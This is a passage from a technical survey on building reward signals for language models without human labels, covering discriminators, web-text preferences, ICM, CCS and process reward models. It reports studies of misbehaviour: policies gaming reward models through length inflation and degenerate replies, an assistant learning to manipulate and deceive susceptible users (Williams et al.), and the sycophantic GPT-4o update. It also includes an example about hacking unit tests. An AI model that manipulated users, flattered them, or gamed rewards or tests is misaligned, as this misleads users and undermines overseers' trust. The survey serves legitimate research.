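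Reinforcement learning gave larger gains. The table shows, for each training method, how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Training | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| The judge's two marks as the reward, without a discriminator | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the judge's two marks | 73.8% |
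| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning, but PARED after fine-tuning did best, so the demonstrations were still useful after the model had learned to imitate them. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat fine-tuning, by 64.6 per cent to 57.9 per cent.

It is less clear how much of the reward came from the demonstrations, because two of the eight numbers are already a judge's ratings of quality. On Qwen, PARED's learned combination of the numbers beat an average of the two ratings by 12 points after fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, the average did better, with a win rate of 75.9 per cent against PARED's 61.8.

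The discriminator still rewarded style when it was restricted to eight numbers, because one of them was length. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminator almost always scored the policy's responses as more expert than the experts' own, but the win rate after fine-tuning was only 58.1 per cent. The coefficients showed that extra length raised the score for both audiences. Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses near 648 tokens. Removing length from the eight numbers worked about as well after fine-tuning, with a win rate of 84.6 per cent, and raised PARED's win rate without fine-tuning from 72.1 to 84.6 per cent.

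A short list of features also means the reward can't reflect anything left off the list. If no feature reflects factual accuracy, replies A and C can look identical to the discriminator, and no number of demonstrations will make it prefer A. Even for the listed features, this kind of discriminator can detect only differences in the averages of its 44 terms, so once the policy matches those averages, the reward provides no further training signal.

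### Web pages as preference data

Every passage of web text comes with a true continuation, though its writers are not designated experts. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use these continuations to build comparisons without annotators. They join mathematical web pages into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the preferred response. The rejected responses are the continuations from the other chunks in the same training batch. A batch of 32 chunks yields 32 prompts with 31 comparisons each, a total of 992. The reward model trains on these comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

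The whole training run used 11 million tokens. That is about 7,000 chunks and, with batches of 32, some 220,000 comparisons.

What this teaches the reward model follows from the same argument as for the discriminator. When the preferred response comes from one distribution and the rejected one from another, the best score under the Bradley-Terry loss is the log ratio of the two, up to a constant for each prompt. Here it is

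$$s(p, r) = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(r \mid p)$ is the probability of continuation $r$ after prompt $p$, and $P(r)$ is its probability as a rejected passage. A high score means that the text fits this prompt much better than it fits prompts in general. The measure captures relevance and coherence, which matter in a chain of mathematical reasoning, but a common mistake can also follow very naturally from its prompt.

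The rejected passages have to be hard to distinguish from the preferred one. If they come from unrelated pages, the reward model can succeed by matching topics. Cutting chunks at arbitrary points, even mid-sentence, left neighbouring pieces of the same page in one batch, so the model could no longer pick the right passage by topic alone. This raised the score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the untrained model. Cutting only at sentence boundaries, which also mixed passages from more varied sources, raised it by 0.8 points.

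RewardBench and its harder successor RewardBench 2 test whether a reward model scores a known better response above worse ones. The web-trained models scored as follows:

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 |

These gains are meaningful for 11 million tokens of unlabelled text, and they extended to safety questions, which the training pages did not cover. The absolute scores are still modest. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 here, whereas the same model reaches 74.7 in Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

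The web-trained models came closer to Skywork when choosing between solutions to maths problems. On GSM8K, with solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they improved best-of-n accuracy by a little over 5 points compared with an untrained reward model (the paper gives both 5.2 and 5.4). On a 500-problem sample of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy generally rose as n grew to 32, and the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was competitive with the Skywork models. The gains compare the best accuracy on each curve, which slightly overstates the benefit because a developer without an answer key couldn't know where the peak was.

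Best-of-n selection depended on a loss term that penalises large positive or negative scores. Without it, the gain on GSM8K was 2.8 points, and at large n the reward model did worse than picking a solution at random. Fan and colleagues suggest that noisy training data led the reward model to give a few bad solutions extremely high scores, and a larger sample is more likely to include one.

They also used the reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems for policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

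| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a reward model | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

The smaller policy improved by 15.2 points on MATH with the web-trained reward, and by 13.1 points with the reward model in the untrained row, whose scoring layer was still random. Training on web text therefore added 2.1 points on MATH and about 1 point in each of the other three columns. Every figure is the best of five passes through the training data, as measured on the test problems. Fan and colleagues show that web text contains a usable preference signal, but its measured contribution in reinforcement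 learning is small.

### Reading a reward from a model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary pretraining already produces a reward model, so nobody needs to train another. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this requires that the writers of the training text be close to optimal experts and that each token count as one action in a process where the next state is the text so far plus that token.

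The argument starts from the logits, the raw numbers that a language model assigns to each possible next token. Write $f(s, a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after text $s$. The model turns logits into probabilities like this:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s, a)}}{e^{V(s)}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{f(s, a')}$$

If the writers were near-optimal, the logit acts as an estimate of all the reward still to come after choosing $a$, including a bonus for keeping options open, and $V(s)$ is the value of the position before the choice. The reward for the token itself is what remains after subtracting the value of the new position $s'$:

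$$r(s, a) = f(s, a) - V(s')$$

Adding this up over a whole response makes the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x) - V(\text{end})$$

$V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the value at the end of a response is zero by convention, so the reward read from the logits ranks two responses to the same prompt by their probability under the model. The token-by-token version distributes the credit differently across each response but can't change that ranking.

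So the result depends heavily on the assumption about the writers. In text by careful pharmacists, the probable answer about ibuprofen may well be right. On a forum where most people repeat the same bad advice, that advice is probable and earns the higher reward. *LC-ERD* (2026), which uses a similar derivation, argues that the reward recovered this way is unique, in that it is the smallest one consistent with the text. Choosing the smallest gives a single answer, but it is a convention for picking among rewards that explain the text equally well. It gives no evidence that the chosen reward matches what people value.

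Rewarding probability also favours bland text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this "triviality" bias. A policy that maximises the log-probability of each token drifts towards the most predictable token. Longer replies also score lower, because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has probability one half, a reply of 50 tokens has a log-probability of −35 and a reply of 200 tokens has −139. The paper's correction compares a model specialised in good writing of the desired kind with a general model, so that text gets less reward for merely being common.

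That correction brings the method closer to the other two, which are log ratios already.

| Method | Text scores highly if it is likely | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on demonstrations | among expert responses | the policy's own responses |
| Web-text reward model | after this passage | rejected continuations from the same batch |
| Logits | after this prompt, according to the model | nothing |

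Comparing the experts' writing with the policy's removes whatever they share from the reward. If both are equally polite, for example, the discriminator gives no reward for politeness. Without a comparison, every feature of probable text is rewarded, including clichés.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

Another approach reverses the prediction, scoring a response by how well the prompt can be predicted from it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe their version, CARP, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They used 20,000 prompts with four responses each to train a simple decoder that predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from one of the response. A response scores well if the decoder's error is small. Flattery and padding can go with any prompt, so they should contribute little to the prediction.

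In tests on 300 human-preferred responses, the decoder scored the original above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7 per cent of the time. It scored the preferred response above the rejected one 48.7 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. So the score can't replace human preferences, and Lu and colleagues use it to adjust the loss of a reward model that still trains on 70,000 preference pairs. The adjusted loss requires a larger reward gap between the two responses when the prompt is easier to infer from the preferred one.

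The adjustment raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters. It also reduced length bias. The ordinary reward model favoured the longer of two versions with the same content about three times in four, while the adjusted model did so about half the time. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent, because a refusal often contains little trace of the question. The wrong reply C would do well on this score because it is entirely about ibuprofen and blood pressure.

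### What users do next

Once an assistant is in use, its users also provide feedback when they click thumbs up or down, edit a draft, rephrase a request or say thank you. Developers have to convert this feedback into scores for the assistant's responses.

| Reaction | Common conversion | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A positive or negative label for the reply | The reply agreed or disagreed with the user |
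| An edit to the reply | A pair in which the edited text beats the original | The user's personal taste |
| A rephrased request | A negative label for the previous reply | The first request was unclear |
| Thanks | A positive label | Politeness |

A simple model of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sets the probability of a thumbs-up, among users who click, to $\sigma(r(x, y))$. Unlike a comparison, a click concerns a single reply, so the fitted scores have a natural zero, where half the clicks are thumbs-up. Clicks therefore give a value for the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined, but that value also reflects everything else about the prompt that affects clicking. For example, people with unwelcome medical news may click thumbs-down more often than people planning holidays, even if they get equally good replies.

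Written reactions require an extra step, in which a language model reads the conversation and decides whether a message contains feedback. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback Is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend annotated a sample of real conversations by hand and found explicit feedback in as many as 30 per cent of them. They then used an automatic extractor to collect hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations. Models trained on these examples outperformed their baselines.

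A user's follow-up message, such as "shorter, please, and for a ten-year-old", can show how the previous reply should change. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such messages to rewrite the original reply, then train on pairs in which the rewrite is preferred to the original. They used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and report better personalisation and instruction-following.

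Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of logs, WildChat and LMSYS. It compared using only the direction of the feedback, good or bad, with also using its content, such as a request for clarification. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex. In the paper's subtitle, Liu and colleagues describe user feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". One plausible reason is that a follow-up often adds a requirement the user hadn't mentioned. Training the model to meet that requirement in its earlier reply requires it to guess, and penalises a reply that was good given the information available.

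Consistently misleading reactions are a more serious problem than noise, which would average out over enough conversations. The user who asks about ibuprofen may well thank the assistant for reply C, which is fluent, friendly and wrong, because someone who could spot the error would have had less need to ask. If the user's blood pressure rises a week later, the log won't record it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that optimising for such reactions can teach an assistant to manipulate and deceive. They trained the assistant to win approval from users simulated by language models, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the assistant learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally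 with the rest, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Real people may be harder or easier to win over, but the result showed that a small group of susceptible users can be enough to teach the behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, it published a fuller account, which explained how the update had passed review.

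OpenAI's standard pre-release tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also used in training. A model that had learned to please the people who click would therefore be expected to pass.

The warning came from expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and form an opinion of it. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy as such. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the model.

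The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI still described a thumbs-down as usually meaning that something had gone wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies. The changes it announced were mostly to how it checks models before launch. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try models early, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

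## Labels drawn from a pretrained model's consistency

Predicting text well takes some information about truth. For example, a model can more easily predict a forum post that corrects an error if it can tell that the earlier post was wrong. Pretraining may therefore give a model an internal representation of truth, even if its output repeats common mistakes because they are likely text. It may perhaps also produce representations of helpfulness and harmlessness. Several methods try to extract such representations without labels. They search for a coherent way to label many statements at once, assuming that the most coherent labelling is the correct one.

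### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while producing its output. It writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version is true. It records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This removes most of the difference caused by the two texts ending in different words.

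A small classifier called a probe then turns each version's activations into a probability that the version is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy that condition, so the other term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

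Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS could still recover most of the correct answers from the model's activations, and its accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

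The loss does not identify which answers are true, because exchanging 0.9 and 0.1 for every question leaves it unchanged. Similarly, comparisons cannot distinguish an annotator who wants good replies from one who wants bad replies and reliably errs. Burns and colleagues tried both directions on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, but choosing the direction this way requires the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose it that would, in principle, need no labels, using statements joined by "and".

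*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, instead of truth. The probe only has to output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. A simple probe cannot express every such property, so what it finds in practice depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

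To test this, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods had separated positive reviews from negative ones well, but their accuracy now fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests) showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

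One of the simpler methods uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the paired activations differ most, without a consistency loss. Its predictions were similar to those of CCS, so consistency probably contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in later methods, because a model may represent what a particular person would say as well as what is true, and both are consistent.

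### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) proposed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that looks for coherence between the labels of different examples. ICM labels claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" as True or False, using a pretrained model's next-token probabilities rather than its activations.

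ICM measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim $x_i$, it shows the model all the other claims with their current labels and reads off the probability of the label $y_i$. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the labelled dataset $D$:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model. The score is high if the labels follow one concept that the model can pick up from examples. A dataset in which every label is True would also score well, so ICM subtracts the number of contradictions, $I(D)$:

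$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

The contradiction rules are basic. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct, and if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements of the form "A is more harmless than B". In $x_1$, A is lying and B is honesty, and $x_2$ swaps the two. In $x_3$, A is hacking unit tests (getting a program through its checks by cheating) and B is writing correct code, and $x_4$ swaps the two.

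Exactly one member of each pair must be true, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. The table shows three of these, along with the one in which everything is labelled true. The probabilities are invented, and $\alpha$ is 50, the paper's starting value. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Probability of each label, given the others | $\alpha P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
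|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.99 | −2.0 | 4 | −6.0 |

Among the consistent labellings, the intended one scores highest. Its exact reverse is also coherent, because it labels the statements by harmfulness instead of harmlessness. The reverse scores lower only because the statements contain the word "harmless" and the model has learned how people use that word. Unlike the CCS loss, ICM can therefore distinguish the intended labelling from its reverse, provided that the model uses "harmless" as the developer does.

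In this example, calling everything true scores best of all, because the penalty for contradictions is small compared with $50\,P(D)$. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U(D)$ alone did leave many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, strongly favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to a labelled one. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled.
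3. Give the claim its most probable label, given all the current labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and choose the one with the highest $U(D)$.
5. Keep the change if $U(D)$ has risen. If it has fallen by $\delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and declines, as in simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some changes that make the result worse early on to avoid getting stuck. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a fall of 2 in $U(D)$ with probability 0.82 at the first iteration and 0.21 at the thousandth. The search makes the repair before deciding whether to keep a change, so a correct new label can lead it to correct an earlier wrong one instead of being rejected for conflicting with it. The search took between two and four iterations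 per claim on average.

### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and measured accuracy on held-out claims. TruthfulQA questions are about common misconceptions. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a worked solution is correct, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The last task in the table is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

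| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's trusted labels | Human annotators' labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM came within about a point of training on trusted labels. The team doubted this at first, so they repeated the runs, removed the labels from the data files, and had one co-author replicate the result with separate code on another model.

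The Alpaca result is the most relevant to reward modelling and the hardest to interpret. Its training labels came from one annotator per pair, while its test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority's choice somewhat better than single annotators' labels did, but a majority of four can share a mistake. The blog task shows more clearly that a model can outperform its potential supervisors, since five recruited annotators reached only about 60 per cent accuracy.

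Trusted labels that were randomly corrupted to match ICM's accuracy gave worse results than ICM's labels. ICM's errors probably follow the model's own version of the concept, which makes them easier to learn but also more systematic. Results dropped only moderately when the search started from eight wrong labels instead of eight random ones. Without the contradiction rules, results changed little on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every pair the same label.

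Wen and colleagues also built a test they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs in which only one poem did. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than random guessing. ICM can find only salient concepts, meaning those prominent enough in the model's representations to guide its predictions without labels. The model has to learn an unusual preference, or a company's own policy on medical advice, from a description or labelled examples.

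### Training Claude on ICM labels

The largest experiment used the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Standard ICM has to fit all the labelled claims into one prompt, which is impossible with thousands of long conversations. The team instead divided the data into groups, fine-tuned a model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one with the highest confidence. They repeated this for every group, over several rounds.

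They labelled which reply was more "helpful, harmless, and honest" in each of 5,000 pairs, and trained a reward model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on a mix of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained on ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. On the chat prompts, it also learned up to 2.5 times as fast. Another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also rate them about equally.

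When tested directly on RewardBench, the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was largest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the human-labelled one reached 66 per cent. But ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 6 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2 per cent with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce.

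People still decided that the assistant should be helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues suggest extending this to a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant's behaviour. ICM would label which reply follows each principle more closely, and people would need to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81 per cent of the time with each of four open models.

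Results on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework, were uneven. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM raised accuracy on everyday moral judgments from 65 to 86 per cent. On utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52 to 60 per cent.

They also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for people of different nationalities, religions and other groups. The pretrained models made errors in 11.97 per cent of cases and their chat versions in 9.85 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for ICM. A consistency method may have an advantage here, because the correct answer is the same for every group.

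To train a reward model, Alizadeh and colleagues first used ICM to label 4,000 examples. They trained an initial reward model on these and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. The final reward model matched the crowd's labels on 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of held-out examples, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained with the final reward model won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model. The paper doesn't identify the judge for those comparisons, so the win rate is weaker evidence than the agreement figures.

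Accuracy in these tests means agreement with annotators. Norm Bank records what its contributors thought, whether or not they were right, and ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases. The results suggest that pretrained models represent common moral opinion well. They provide less evidence about questions on which people disagree, where more than one labelling could be coherent.

### Finding the first wrong step

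A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole solution. Training one usually requires experts to mark the first wrong step in many solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026) replaces those marks with a language model's own probabilities.

To score a guess that step $j$ is the first wrong one, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. The score adds up the log-probabilities of those signs:

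$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the guess is no error, every step gets a plus. Suppose the model assigns a plus a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.5 after the third. Guessing that the second step is wrong scores $\log 0.9 + \log 0.7 = -0.46$. Guessing that the first step is wrong scores −2.30, and guessing either that the third is wrong or that there is no error scores −2.00.

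The method scores about 13 solutions together in one long prompt, so the signs proposed for earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. This resembles ICM's mutual predictability, except that each solution sees only the ones before it. The process reward model outputs a probability distribution $p_\theta(j \mid \tau_n)$ over the position of the first error in each solution $\tau_n$. Training samples a position $j_n$ from each distribution and maximises

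$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1, \dots, j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big)$$

where $S(j_1, \dots, j_N)$ is the average score of the $N$ solutions in the prompt. The entropy $H$ is larger when a distribution is more spread out, so this term discourages premature certainty. With $\gamma = 1$, the predictions became almost certain within 400 training steps and the joint score reached its highest values. Gadetsky and colleagues suspected overfitting and used $\gamma = 3$.

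As with ICM, giving every example the same label could produce a high score. The reward model could place the error at the first step of every solution, or find no errors in any solution. A penalty applies when more than about three-quarters of the predictions in a batch are of these two kinds.

The trained model located errors better than the same language model did when it scored each solution separately. ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions into one score, and that score rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems.

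The reward model averaged 60.1 per cent on three maths benchmarks when used to pick the best of eight solutions. Nine reward models trained with step labels or correct final answers averaged between 60.0 and 60.8, and a perfect selector would have reached 69.1. The differences between the reward models are too small to show which is best.

The differences between them were clearer in reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on the same three benchmarks for policies trained with different rewards. An asterisk marks results from the last checkpoint before the policy began to exploit the reward model in at least one run.

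| Policy | Correct final answers | Supervised process reward model | Unsupervised process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to measure | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to measure | 48.6%* |

The supervised model in this table had the same architecture as the unsupervised one and was trained on the same solutions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained on the supervised model's scores began giving empty or meaningless replies after about 30 iterations. The policy trained on the unsupervised model's scores didn't fail until about iteration 100, when it started writing one correct step and stopping. Both failures caused a sudden drop in reply length, so a developer could have noticed them without an answer key.

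To explain the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues used the ordinary supervised method to train a reward model on labels from the unsupervised method. The empty replies disappeared, but the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. This suggests that the labels, more than the training procedure, determined how the policy exploited the reward.

The method uses no step labels or final answers, but its scoring model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. The method therefore depends more on human supervision than ICM, which starts from a pretrained model.

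### When another concept is more salient

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS. It rules out labellings that follow no recognisable concept, but a wrong concept can be just as predictable as the right one. Suppose a developer uses ICM to compare replies to medical questions. If the model represents fluency more prominently than accuracy, ICM could prefer a fluent but wrong reply about ibuprofen to a terse but correct one, and favour fluency on every other question too. The labels would still predict one another well and contain no contradictions.

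*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods under less favourable conditions. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

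Stating the task in the prompt did not reliably make the labels follow it. When the prompt asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. On news comments, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

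An unbalanced training set can also reduce performance. If every solution in the set is correct, every "True" version is true and every "False" version is false. Subtracting the average activation of each group should then remove the information about truth along with the difference in wording. CCS and PCA did perform much worse on such a set. The same should have happened when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as on a balanced set or better, and the paper has no explanation for this. Most methods also struggled to recognise malicious computer scripts after training mainly on safe ones.

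Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should express little confidence about them. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. This share is 50 per cent if a method is equally confident about both, and approaches 100 if it gives all the opinions middling scores. Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80 per cent of the time, yet none reached 60 per cent on the confidence measure. A reward model trained on such labels could strongly prefer one reply over another when the choice is a matter of taste. However, the mixture is artificial, and some methods partly separated the examples by dataset.

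These results may be too favourable to the unsupervised probes, because Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to choose which direction counted as true. A developer without labels could get the direction wrong and might not notice. The evidence about ICM is indirect, because they tested a method that needs less compute instead. That method repeatedly prompts a model with its own previous labels, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM.

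The remedies helped only partly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting activations into clusters and normalising each separately, so that a distracting feature would stand out less. Canavan and colleagues found that this method brought no appreciable improvement when they added the professor's opinion. They also trained probes on the CCS loss together with labelled examples of an easy task (comparing numbers by size), and combined the scores of many probes.

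Combining PCA probes was the only approach that tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning on the politicians' claims. But one combination, weighted by success on the easy task, was worse at ranking the maths solutions in the mixed dataset. For unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues suggest producing rough labels with a weak classifier, then resampling the examples to balance the classes. They warn that the rough labels could track a more salient feature instead of truth.

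## Rewarding a model for its own confidence or agreement

ICM produces its labels before a reward model trains on them. Related methods have no separate reward model and compute the reward during training from the policy's own outputs. A response scores well if the policy was confident while generating it, or if its answer matches those of other samples. Researchers have used these rewards mostly for maths, on the assumption that confident or common answers tend to be right.

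### Measuring agreement and confidence

Majority voting, the usual measure of agreement, has the policy answer the same question $N$ times and rewards the responses that give the most common answer, $\mathrm{maj}$:

$$r_{\mathrm{vote}}(x, y) = \mathbb{I}\big[\mathrm{Ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1, \dots, y_N)\big]$$

Despite the name, the winner may have far less than half the votes.

Confidence rewards use token probabilities instead. Below, $\pi_t$ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

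| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ |
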